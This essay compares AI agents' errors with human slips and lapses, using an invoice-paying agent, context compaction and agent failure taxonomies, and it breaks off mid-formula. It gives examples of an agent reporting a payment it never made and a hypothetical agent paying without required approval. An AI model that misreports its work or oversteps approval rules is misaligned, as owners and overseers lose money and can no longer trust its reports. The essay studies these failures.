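# Why AI Agents Repeat, Skip and Contradict Their Own Steps, and What Research on Human Slips Can Teach

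## How an AI agent keeps track of what it has done

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent can edit files, search the web, move money or send email, and it may take hundreds of actions before a person looks at the outcome. In runs this long, agents sometimes redo finished work, skip steps they were meant to take, or contradict their earlier actions. People make errors that look much the same. Psychologists have studied these errors since the 1970s as slips and lapses, and engineers have built checklists, reminders and physical blocks to guard against them. How much of that knowledge applies to agents depends on how they keep track of what they have done.

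### The cycle of action and result

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to pay twelve supplier invoices saved in a folder. The agent needs the owner's approval before paying one supplier, Norbury Print, whose bill is invoice 9. Once all twelve payments have gone through, the agent must email the accountant.

To pay an invoice, the model writes a short piece of text that names a tool and its inputs, such as `pay_invoice(7)`. It cannot move money itself, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, reads the text, makes the payment and brings back the bank's reply. An action the agent takes through software in this way is a tool call. *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees.

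*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, a similar coding agent from OpenAI, works. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call or a message for the user. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The requests are stateless, meaning that the server keeps nothing from one request to the next, so every request must include the history. For the invoice agent, the request that leads to payment 8 contains the text of payments 1 to 7, and without that text the model would have no sign that it had paid anything.

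The cycle stops when the model replies with a message and no tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the same rule for agents built on Claude, using the example of an agent fixing failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, and then writes that all three now pass. That reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends, as it would have if the agent had written the same sentence without running the tests. Developers can cap the number of turns or the money spent and add their own checks, but the basic loop does not test whether the job is complete.

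### What the agent can see

An agent's context is the text available to the model when it chooses its next action. It includes the instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far, and every tool call with its result. When the agent pays an invoice, this adds a few lines to the context but changes nothing inside the model. Within a run, the agent has access to its past only through the context, so anything stored elsewhere must be added to the context before it can affect the next choice.

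The context also has a maximum length, the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic lists windows of a million tokens for many of its current models. Agents fill them faster than one might expect because tool results pile up. *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) gives a small example in which a customer service agent handles five support tickets. The agent must fetch, classify, research, prioritise, route, answer and close each one. Its first request to the model is 1,732 tokens long. The seventeenth and last is 10,642 tokens long, and the context still contains help articles and draft replies for tickets closed long before.

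An action record is any trace of a completed step that the agent can consult, in its context or in a file. The simplest kind is the original tool call followed by the bank's reply. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* also describes agents that keep a to-do list or a notes file outside the context and read it back later. One of them, a Claude model playing the video game Pokémon, kept tallies over thousands of steps and used its notes to continue after its context was reset. The invoice agent could likewise add a line to a file after each payment. The file would help only if the agent updated it every time and read it before paying again.

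An agent's past actions may be saved in a log that the agent does not have in view. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's disk, so that the user can rewind or resume a session. But a new session starts with an empty history. An investigator could open the log and see that invoice 7 went out on Tuesday, while an agent starting a new session on Wednesday would have no record of it in view.

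### What happens when the context is compacted

When a context grows too long, most harnesses compact it by replacing the older part with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. In Navid's example, the procedure runs as follows.

1. After each reply, the program compares the length of the context with a threshold.
2. Once the context exceeds the threshold, the program lets any tool calls in progress finish and adds their results to the history.
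3. It sends the history to the model with a request for a summary.
4. It removes the history from the context and puts the summary in its place.
5. The agent continues from the summary.

Navid set the threshold at 5,000 tokens so that compaction would happen within a short demonstration. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 for the automatic version. The first compaction came after two tickets. It replaced fifteen messages with one summary, and the next request shrank to 2,087 tokens. The summary restated the task, listed the two closed tickets with their category, priority and team, noted some quirks of the tools, and gave the next step, fetching ticket 3. It left out the full draft replies and most of the help articles' text.

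A second compaction followed once the agent had closed ticket 4. By then the original record of tickets 1 and 2 was no longer in the context, so the new summary was partly a summary of the first one. Ticket 1 concerned a parcel whose tracking number the customer had reported as invalid. The first summary included the number, but the second left it out. The omission caused no harm, and the agent closed all five tickets. Its tool for fetching work always returned the next unprocessed ticket, so the agent did not have to keep track of which tickets it had processed. The invoice agent has no such tool and has to work out from its records which of the twelve invoices in its folder it has paid.

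What stays in the summary depends heavily on the summariser's instructions. Anthropic's default prompt instructs the model to keep anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Navid also gives a longer prompt for chat applications, which lists completed work, promises made to the user, and whatever would prevent duplicate work. Under the default prompt, the accountant's email stays in the summary if the model counts it as a next step, whereas the longer prompt explicitly mentions promises.

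Harnesses also differ in what they preserve when they summarise a conversation. Anthropic says that early instructions may not survive compaction in its agents, so lasting rules belong in a separate file that the harness inserts into every request. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that the company's current service for developers can also keep the last few turns word for word and summarise only what came before. UK AISI's *Compaction*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a setting in the testing framework Inspect that warns the model to save what it needs to memory before the summary replaces the history. The ban on paying Norbury Print could therefore survive intact in one harness, while in another its survival would depend on the wording of the summary.

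*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) carries the original task instruction forward verbatim and compresses only the record of actions. On programming tasks, it also tells the agent that the working files already contain the earlier work and that it should not start the project again. That instruction makes sense because edits to files outlast the context, whereas what an agent learns from a web search is usually lost unless the agent has made a note of it. In the invoice job, the bank has a record of each payment, which the agent could look up if it had a tool to do so, but an email it has yet to send appears only in the instructions and the agent's plans.

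People also can't always read what replaced the history. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version in which the server returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret, generally alongside some items from the old context. If an agent using this version paid an invoice twice, its owner could not read the item to check whether it recorded the first payment.

Once the summary is in place, the agent has nothing to compare it with. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, point out that every later step depends on the summary, so if it is wrong, the agent's behaviour is consistent with the error and looks coherent. In one of their cases, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the code broke. In another case, an agent was checking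 three candidate answers to a research question. The summary left out the correct one, and the agent never went back to it. Their system lets the agent keep working from the full context while a second process writes the summary, then tests the summary against what the agent did in the meantime.

### Three ways for the invoice job to go wrong

Here is part of a run in which the agent pays invoice 7 twice. Each line gives a tool call and its result.

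```
pay_invoice(6)     -> paid
pay_invoice(7)     -> paid
pay_invoice(7)     -> paid
pay_invoice(8)     -> paid
```

In this failure, called repeating, the agent carries out a completed step again although the task does not call for it. The agent that fixed the failing tests was right to run them twice, so that does not count as repeating.

In another run, every payment is correct and the owner has approved invoice 9.

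```
pay_invoice(11)    -> paid
pay_invoice(12)    -> paid
run ends with a message to the owner: "All twelve invoices are paid."
```

Skipping means leaving out a step the task required. Here, the agent has not emailed the accountant. Everything in its closing message is true, but the message contains no tool call, so the harness treats the run as finished.

In the last run the agent asks for approval, gets no answer, and moves on to the remaining invoices.

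```
request_approval(9)    -> request sent, no answer yet
pay_invoice(10)        -> paid
pay_invoice(11)        -> paid
pay_invoice(12)        -> paid
send_email(accountant, "All twelve invoices are paid.")    -> sent
```

The agent followed the rule about Norbury Print and did not pay invoice 9. It then reported that it had paid, but its own record shows no payment. Contradicting includes both false reports like this one and actions that conflict with the agent's earlier steps.

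The harm these errors do depends on whether someone can undo them. Reading an invoice twice wastes a little time and computing. Anthropic notes that its coding agent can reverse its edits to files, because it saves a copy first, but cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases. Payments and emails can't be reversed this way either, so if an agent pays invoice 7 twice, the firm has to ask its supplier for a refund. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that run on without an effective limit, lists repeated outside effects among the harms, along with the bill for computing. Its examples of actions with such effects include updating databases and creating support tickets.

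A skipped email produces no error, so the omission may go unnoticed until the accountant asks why the month's books are still open. The false report is arguably worse, because people use reports to decide what to check. The accountant enters invoice 9 as settled, and Norbury Print goes unpaid until it complains. The claim also stays in the agent's context, where the agent may later treat it as a record of a payment.

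### Same symptom, different cause

These errors look like absent-mindedness. People pay a bill twice, forget to send a message they meant to send, and say confidently that they locked a door they left open. Checklists help people avoid such slips, but that alone doesn't show that they would help an agent.

But the trace of the double payment is compatible with several causes. The harness may have compacted the context between the two payments, and the summary may have listed invoice 7 as next. In that case the agent acted sensibly on a bad record, and checking a payment file before each payment should help. Or there may have been no compaction, and the first payment was still in the context, one line above, when the model produced the second call. Another record might not help then, since the agent already had one and still paid twice. The fault could also lie outside the agent, for example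 in a payment tool that sends the same request twice. That would need a fix in the payment system, which could refuse a second payment against the same invoice number.

That last remedy would prevent the second payment in all three cases, but a bad summary or an ignored record could still cause other errors. The checklist helps a person who has lost their place, so whether it helps an agent depends on whether the agent had also lost its place.

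## Slips, lapses and mistakes, and whether an agent can make them

Two people who pay the same bill twice may have made different errors. One forgot the first payment, while the other believed the supplier had sent a second bill. The bank statement looks the same in both cases, so psychologists sort such errors by what the person meant to do. Donald Norman and James Reason built well-known classifications on this idea. Applying them to an AI agent requires working out what the agent meant to do, which is much harder than it is with a person.

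### Norman's three sources of slips

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection and the rest from sources such as Reason's studies and reports of pilot error. His collection included only slips that someone had written down immediately, if possible with what the person had been thinking at the time.

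Norman explains slips in terms of schemas, which are organised units of memory that can direct an action, such as the knowledge of how to brake a car. Schemas form a hierarchy. The parent schema at the top, which Norman equates with the intention ("drive home"), activates child schemas for steering, braking and following the route. Each schema has an activation value, roughly how ready it is to take control, and a set of trigger conditions, the circumstances in which it should do so. A highly active schema can take control even when the situation matches its trigger conditions fairly poorly.

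Norman gives the example of driving home from his university by way of the fish store. The route is almost the same as the usual one, so he needs one extra schema for the turn that differs. If that schema is too weakly active when he reaches the turn, the familiar ones continue to guide his driving and he arrives home without fish, even though he never changed his mind about buying it.

Some slips begin while a person is forming an intention. In a mode error, the person misjudges the situation and does something that would have been right in a different one. Some early text editors had separate modes for typing text and giving commands, and in one of them, typing "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript. In a description error, the intention is too vague to pick out the right object. One person threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which had a similar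 shape but was in a different room. Norman does not count bad goals or bad decisions as slips.

Other slips come from faulty activation. In a capture error, a familiar routine takes over from the intended action, as when someone who had recently been playing cards counted photocopied pages and went on from ten to "Jack, Queen, King". Something in view can also activate the wrong schema. A man assigning a room to a visitor meant to phone the department secretary but dialled the room number in front of him. A schema may also lose its activation too early, which leaves a person staring into the refrigerator and wondering why. Norman includes skipped and repeated steps in this category, such as forgetting the water in the coffee maker or, in an example from Reason, starting to pour a second kettle of water into a pot of freshly made tea.

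The last source of slips is triggering, where the right schema is active but takes control at the wrong moment or never does. A runner who was counting his steps planned to greet a woman on the path, but when she said "Good morning" he answered "Thirty-three". Two schemas can also be triggered together, so that a speaker torn between "close" and "shut" says "clut". People can also mistake thinking of an action for doing it. Someone thinks of asking a colleague to make more coffee, never says it aloud, and later complains that there is none. The invoice agent's report that it had paid Norbury Print somewhat resembles this kind of slip.

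Norman acknowledges that these categories overlap. He thinks most slips have several causes, and he says that starting a car whose engine is already running could count as a repeated step or as a mode error. The categories name presumed causes, and an observer often can't identify the cause from the action alone.

Norman's account of how people catch their slips also helps in thinking about agents. To notice a slip, a person has to compare the act with the intention at the same level of detail. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and then repeated the request several times to the baffled passenger. The driver was apparently checking that the word came out clearly, which it did. A harness that checks tool calls for missing inputs does something similar, and it accepts a second `pay_invoice(7)` because the call is well formed.

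### Reason's slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason also starts from the intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a later restatement of his scheme, he asks whether the person intended to act, whether the action went as planned, and whether it achieved what the person wanted. If the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip (a failure in carrying out the action) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If it went as planned but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake.

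In his medical examples, a doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who does not know that the dose needs adjusting.

Reason took a scheme of three levels of behaviour from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, according to a Flight Safety Foundation review of one of Reason's later books. De Montfort University's *Types of Error* defines skill-based behaviour as well learned and largely automatic, rule-based behaviour as applying a stored rule to a situation the person recognises, and knowledge-based behaviour as thinking the problem through. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level. The doctor with the wrong formula made a rule-based mistake, and the junior doctor made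 a knowledge-based one. In the reviewed book, Reason says mistakes are usually harder to detect than slips because it is not always obvious what a good plan would have been.

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data*, a study of accidents among construction workers, gives the example of people who climb without the protective equipment they know they should wear. Their memory and movements did not fail, so reminding them of the rule may do little.

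Reason's *Human Error* (1990) divides skill-level errors into inattention and overattention, and the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* lists the types under each. Inattention covers capture errors and steps left out after an interruption. Overattention means checking at the wrong moment, as when a person stops in the middle of a routine to work out where they are in it. They can then repeat a step because they think they are less far along than they are, or skip one because they think they are further along.

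Reason's evidence came largely from diaries, as Clark (2010) describes in *Oops! I can't believe I did that!!*, a doctoral thesis on action slips. In the first study, 35 people spent two weeks writing down every time they did something other than what they had intended, and reported 433 incidents. In a second study, Reason asked 63 people for more detail: what they had meant to do, what they did instead, their mental and physical state, and their surroundings. He sorted the slips into repetitions, omissions, intrusions of an action that did not belong, and actions on the wrong object.

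*A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* (Jonsdottir, Adolfsdottir and colleagues, 2007) repeated the exercise with 189 volunteers and found an average of 6.4 slips per person in a week. Reason's first group averaged about 6.2. The two figures are encouragingly close, but both count only the errors that people noticed and recorded. Reason writes that many errors escape the notice of both the person who makes them and anyone nearby. Abigail Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* uses a diary of nearly 600 errors to classify how people notice their errors, but such a diary can't include the ones nobody noticed. Norman refused to publish frequencies for this reason. He thought that accurate rates would probably require video of long stretches of ordinary behaviour.

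With agents, researchers have something close to that video. A harness can save every tool call and its result, so researchers can count errors that the agent never noticed. But the log doesn't contain a statement of the agent's intention that they can trust without checking.

### Where to look for an agent's intention

A slip requires an intention that is separate from the act and still sound when the act goes wrong. When the invoice agent paid all twelve bills but never emailed the accountant, we might look for its intention in the user's instruction, in a plan the agent wrote, or in its answer when asked what it meant to do.

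The instruction is the easiest to inspect. The owner asked for an email and the agent sent none. But the instruction expresses the owner's intention, which the agent may have misread. An employee who doesn't send the email because they think it is the owner's job has made a mistake, since the plan itself was wrong, and the agent could have made the same mistake. If compaction removed the instruction from the context, the agent no longer had an intention to depart from.

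A written plan is a better candidate. Many agents make a to-do list, and reasoning models write out their thinking before they act. If an agent's list includes "email the accountant" and the run ends without the agent sending that email, the agent has departed from its own plan. Such a plan is fairly close to Norman's parent schema, which also exists before the act and is more general than it.

The serious objection is that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. In Norman's theory, an intention activates the schemas below it, so it helps cause what the person does. A plan in the context is text that the model reads before its next choice, and it may influence that choice a great deal or hardly at all. *Contextual Drag* (2026) offers some evidence on how much a stated judgement affects what follows. The researchers gave models a wrong draft solution to Game of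 24, a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers. They then looked only at runs where the model had correctly declared the draft wrong. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse than when it solved the puzzle without a draft. Models in Nvidia's Nemotron family partly recovered, and in some cases did better than without a draft. So a model can correctly reject a draft in writing and still go on as though it had not, although this varies a lot between models.

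People also act against their stated intentions. In *The Psychology of Slips* (Sellen and Norman, 1992), someone reports putting the chain on a door "all the while thinking that it wasn't what I wanted to do". A slip is a gap between intention and act, so finding such a gap in an agent's behaviour is no reason to deny that it made a slip. The difficulty is showing that the agent ever had the intention it stated. With people, there is often further evidence, as when one of Norman's informants bit into someone else's bread and said, "Oh my goodness, I'm eating yours." An agent may produce an equally natural apology, but it learned to write from text in which people apologise for their errors, so its apology is weaker evidence of what it had intended.

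The last option is to ask the agent, which is closest to what the diary studies did. One could stop the run before its final message and ask what is left to do. If the agent mentions the email, the information was available to it. But the question draws attention to unfinished work, so the model may be finding the instruction in the context only because someone asked. In people too, recalling an intention when asked is a different ability from acting on it unprompted. Asking after the error is even less reliable, because the context then contains the outcome and the model can make up a reason that fits it.

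On balance, the written plan is the most useful of the three, and the instruction is the standard for judging whether the plan was right. An agent's slip is then an action that departs from a correct plan the agent has written and can still see. This definition does not describe what goes on inside the model. It also leaves out agents that write no plan, whose errors may be impossible to class as slips or mistakes.

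### Automatic and attended action

Both psychologists tie slips to attention. Norman and Shallice's *Attention to Action* distinguishes automatic action from action under deliberate control. In their model, which Clark sets out, one system runs well-learned actions with very little attention. A second, supervisory system handles new or dangerous tasks, and also the points in a routine where the person must choose how to go on. If the supervisory system is occupied with something else at such a point, the person follows habit. Slips therefore happen mostly to people who are good at what they are doing, because novices have to concentrate.

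Agents have no evident split between automatic and attended action. The model produces a routine payment and the hardest decision in the job by the same process, and it doesn't pay invoice 7 while working on invoice 9. The closest equivalent to attended action may be the reasoning some models write out before they answer, which takes more computation and often gives better results. But human attention is limited, so a phone call can distract someone from the kettle, whereas an agent that reasons at length about one step doesn't have to neglect another task running automatically in the meantime.

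Inattention in Reason's sense therefore has no clear meaning for an agent. Overattention, which can cause errors in people, may even help an agent. A person who stops halfway and asks "where am I?" often has no memory to consult, because Reason explains that people do not take in familiar actions while they perform them. An agent can read the record of its earlier steps, so the check should help as long as the record exists and is correct.

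### Failing with a perfect plan

If an agent can make slips, it should sometimes go wrong even when given a perfect plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task to test this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model sees a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −5, the right answers are 12 and then 7. The task provides both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so only the execution can fail.

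They ran the task on seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

Some decline is to be expected. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, and never corrects itself, its chance of getting through *t* steps without an error is *p* to the power *t*. The length *H* at which that chance falls to a chosen level *s* is

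*H* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

With *s* at one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right lasts about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right lasts about 693. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore lets a model complete a much longer task. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress looks slow when measured on single steps, though it may be fast when measured on long tasks.

But *p* did not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. An early error therefore did not automatically make later turns count as wrong, but accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

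One possible reason for the drop in accuracy was the length of the context. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After a history with no errors, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, so length explained part of the drop. But accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models are trained to produce a likely continuation of the preceding text, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

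People usually improve with practice, as the paper notes, and nothing in Norman's list works quite like self-conditioning. The closest item in Reason's list is priming. In a children's game, answering a series of questions with "oak", "croak", "joke" and "cloak" leads most people to call the white of an egg the yolk. But those earlier answers are all correct and share a sound, while the earlier answers in the experiment with running totals had nothing in common except that they were wrong.

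The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of nothing but errors as after an error-free one. Training that rewards success may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. They may also have worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Models that did not reason this way did better when the history was removed, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

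This is good evidence that execution can fail by itself, as the definition of a slip requires. It is weaker evidence about the invoice agent's errors, because adding a number wrongly differs from paying twice or forgetting an email, and the task allows only one correct action at each turn. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

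### What later studies changed

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a simpler task, keeping a counter that goes up by one at each step and that the model writes down and reads back. The models kept the counter correctly where they had failed to keep the running total, plausibly because the total required a lookup and a two-digit addition in every turn. Inserting blocks of other text into the context harmed the counter far more than the model's work on the current item. If this carries over to larger jobs, an agent that has just read a long email thread would be more likely to lose count of the invoices than to get the next payment wrong.

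Some errors spread by copying. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered hard multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers from the user or from their own earlier turns. More than 75% of their wrong answers repeated an error already in the context. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer there, whether or not it was right. Copying can hardly explain the errors in the running totals, where each turn had a new answer. There may be two effects, then. A model can repeat a particular error from its context, and earlier errors can also make it more likely to make new ones.

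*Contextual Drag* suggests a limit to what thinking can do. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, yet the wrong draft still misled it after identifying it as wrong. The draft was for the same puzzle the model had to solve, whereas Sinha's thinking models could do each new addition without using their old answers. An agent repairing its own faulty work is more often in GPT-OSS-20B's position.

The most important revision concerns tasks with effects outside the conversation. Correcting the history can completely remove an error from a running total, but it can't undo a payment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents mid-task and saved both the history and the exact state of the agents' data. They then changed one or the other and let a model, usually a different one, continue the task.

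One experiment used 319 such states in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, for example the wrong venue in a weekly plan. When a note pointed out the error and gave the right value, the model got 66% of its next targets right, against 51% with an empty note of the same length. When the history was instead rewritten so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value all along, the model got 44% right, against 50% when the error was left in the history. Both the note and the rewritten history showed the right value. One explanation, which the study leaves open, is that the model reads its history as a list of what is still to do, and a corrected history hides a job that needs doing.

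A second experiment used simulated everyday apps. The researchers independently varied whether the history showed a database change as successful and whether the database contained the change. When the change was missing, a report of success cut the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, the same report raised the share from 38% to 49%. The researchers created these mismatches, but some also occur without intervention. In the runs that supplied the 319 states, agents declared 1,074 tasks done. In 393 of those tasks, a wrong value was in place, and the tool had confirmed to the agent that this value was entered.

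An agent that skips a payment because its history lists the payment as made has not had a lapse in the human sense, because it correctly recalled the history it was given. Cleaning up an agent's history, which seemed to fix self-conditioning, could therefore cause the omissions it is meant to prevent.

### How researchers classify agent failures

Researchers who study failed runs have built classifications mostly by reading transcripts and grouping what they found. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 200 tasks run by teams of agents. Their taxonomy, MAST, groups 14 failure modes under poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Agreement between the people labelling the runs rose from 0.24 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect, after they revised the definitions.

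In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs by the first failure from which the agent did not recover. Two of their nine categories come close to Reason's main distinction. In one, the agent departs from a correct plan or instruction, and in the other, it misreads the user's goal and forms a wrong plan. Their percentages work out at 41 runs in the first category and 13 in the second. This is weak evidence that agents make more slips than mistakes, because the first category is very broad. It includes breaches of policy and instructions that the agent ignored from the start, and some of those would be mistakes or violations in a person.

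*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten failure modes, including the step loop, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without justification, and the action mismatch, in which its action contradicts its reasoning. The paper also distinguishes information that was missing from the model's input from information that was there but overlooked. *TRACE* (Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues), a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses only three categories to cover around 10,000 runs: failures of action and plan, of monitoring, and of evaluating the outcome.

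The table pairs these categories with the human ones closest in definition. The pairings for TRACE are the loosest because its categories are so broad.

| Human class | Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | Barke and colleagues (AgentRx) | Bi and colleagues | Chowdhury and colleagues (TRACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: the act departs from a sound plan | Reasoning–action mismatch | Failure to follow instructions or plan | Action mismatch | Action–plan failure |
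| Lapse: an intended step is missing | Premature termination; loss of conversation history | Failure to follow instructions or plan | Premature termination; overlooked context | Monitoring failure |
| Slip or lapse: a finished step happens again | Step repetition | Failure to follow instructions or plan | Step loop | Monitoring failure |
| Slip of recognition: a signal is misread | No close match | Misinterpretation of tool output | No close match | No close match |
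| Mistake: the plan is wrong | Task derailment, in part | Misalignment of intent and plan | No close match | Action–plan failure |
| Violation: a deliberate breach of a rule | Disobeying the task, if deliberate | Breach of policy, if deliberate | Not following instructions, if deliberate | No close match |
| Error missed by a check | Missing or incorrect verification | No close match | No close match | Outcome evaluation failure |
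| No human class | No close match | System failure; guardrails triggered | Missing context; execution failure | No close match |

The agent classifications fit the human categories poorly in several places. They mostly label a behaviour, such as repeating a step, without identifying which of its possible causes produced it. Cemri and colleagues classify step repetition as a specification problem, which attributes it to how someone designed the system. That may be sensible, but people who repeat a step, such as making tea twice, don't usually blame the design of their surroundings.

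Missing context doesn't really fit Reason's scheme either. He classifies errors by what happened to a person's intention, but an agent whose harness dropped an instruction is more like a worker who never received it. Bi and colleagues are right to separate missing context from overlooking something in view, because only missing context calls for a change to the harness.

Barke and colleagues put 52 of the 170 runs in the category of misread tool output, more than in any other. Reason's classification includes misread signals, as with train drivers who see a red light as green because they expect green. But an agent that draws a wrong conclusion from a long table of results may have reasoned badly about what it read, which is closer to a mistake.

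Violations are even harder to attribute to an agent, because they depend on a deliberate choice. Suppose the invoice agent pays Norbury Print without approval. If it no longer had the approval rule, it didn't commit a violation. If its written reasoning includes "the owner is slow to answer, so I will pay anyway", calling the payment a violation seems fair, though the doubts about written reasoning still apply. Without such a sentence, the payment alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent chose to break the rule.

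Many agent failures come from faults in the surrounding software rather than from the model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults in the software of 40 agent projects. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that the projects relied on (21.9%). Runs that got stuck in a loop were often associated with an incorrectly set stopping condition. In such a run, the agent repeats its steps as an absent-minded person might, but developers can fix the fault by correcting the stopping condition in the code.

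The agent studies also miss some errors, much as the diaries miss errors that people failed to notice. Barke and colleagues studied only runs that had failed. They marked every failure in those runs, including ones the agent recovered from, but their collection leaves out slips in runs that ended well.

### Diagnosing a single failure

Investigators can do more than label a particular failure. If an agent's context and data were saved, they can restart it from the moment before a slip, which is impossible with a person. Pakhomov and colleagues tested their method of restoring one kind of task on 200 saved states. When the restored copies followed the same script as the live run, they always ended in the same final state. An investigator could restore the invoice agent to the point just before its closing message and ask three questions about the missing email.

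1. **Was the instruction still in the context?** The place to look is the text that the harness sent to the model in its last request, since the user's log may contain things the model no longer had. If the instruction is absent, the harness or the summary lost it. The remedy is to carry the instruction forward word for word.
2. **Could the agent state it when asked?** The investigator should put a neutral question, such as "What remains to be done?", to several copies and keep the answers out of the original run. If the copies don't mention the email although the instruction is there, the model is overlooking something in view. Restating the instruction near the end of the context may then help.
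3. **Did its plan include it?** If the agent wrote a plan that leaves out the email, or gives the job to the owner, the error is a mistake and the instruction probably needs rewording. If the plan lists the email and the run ends without it, the agent has made a slip. If the agent wrote no plan, the question has no answer.

It also helps to let several restored copies continue without intervention. A model's choices can vary between runs, so the number of copies that leave out the email may be anywhere from one in twenty to all twenty. A rare omission looks more like human absent-mindedness, while a constant one suggests that something in the context is leading the agent to stop. Before any of this, the investigator should compare the agent's record with the bank and the outbox, in case the email did go out or a payment did not.

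People will have to do much of this work themselves for now. When Bi and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 diagnose failures on its own, it was correct about 18% of the time. Their more structured method did better but was still often wrong. Barke's annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes for each run.

This effort helps in choosing a remedy. Suppose the agent didn't send the email, even though the instruction was in its context, its plan listed the email, and it named the email when asked. Another reminder would give it no new information, so it would make more sense to have the harness keep the run from ending until the email has been sent.

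## Repeating a step already done

Someone who takes a pill every morning may not remember whether they have taken today's. If they guess wrong, they take a double dose or none. This is a failure of what psychologists call output monitoring, or keeping track of which intended actions one has already carried out. An agent that pays the same invoice twice seems to have the same trouble, though both people and agents repeat actions for more than one reason.

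### How people lose track of what they have done

Koriat, Ben-Zur and Sheffer (1988) named their study of output monitoring *Telling the Same Story Twice*, after the most familiar sign that such monitoring has failed. The speaker remembers the story but forgets having told it to this listener. In their experiments, older adults repeated themselves more than younger ones.

Habitual actions are the hardest to track because people barely notice themselves doing them. People also easily misdate the ones they remember, because swallowing a pill today looks just like swallowing one yesterday. *Habitual Prospective Memory and Aging* (Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues, 1998) recreated the problem in the laboratory by asking people to press a key exactly once during each of a series of short tasks. Older adults were more likely to press it a second time, particularly when another task kept them busy.

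Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012) found that people can repeat a completed action even when they have no doubt that they completed it. In *Whoops, I Did It Again*, they asked younger and older adults to press the Q key whenever the word "corn" or "dancer" appeared on a screen. Later they told the participants that this task was finished and gave them a new one, judging whether strings of letters were real words. When "corn" or "dancer" appeared in the new task, the word still triggered some participants to press Q, older adults more often than younger ones.

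A diary of pills taken would help the person at the cabinet. A similar record would probably help the people who pressed Q less, because they already had the information they needed.

### What counts as a loop

Repeating an action can be sensible, so a count of errors should exclude those cases. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets the same result, so the repeat adds no information.

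Their detector compares each step with all the earlier ones. It represents step *t* by a pair, the tool call *a* and the result *o*:

*x*ₜ = (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

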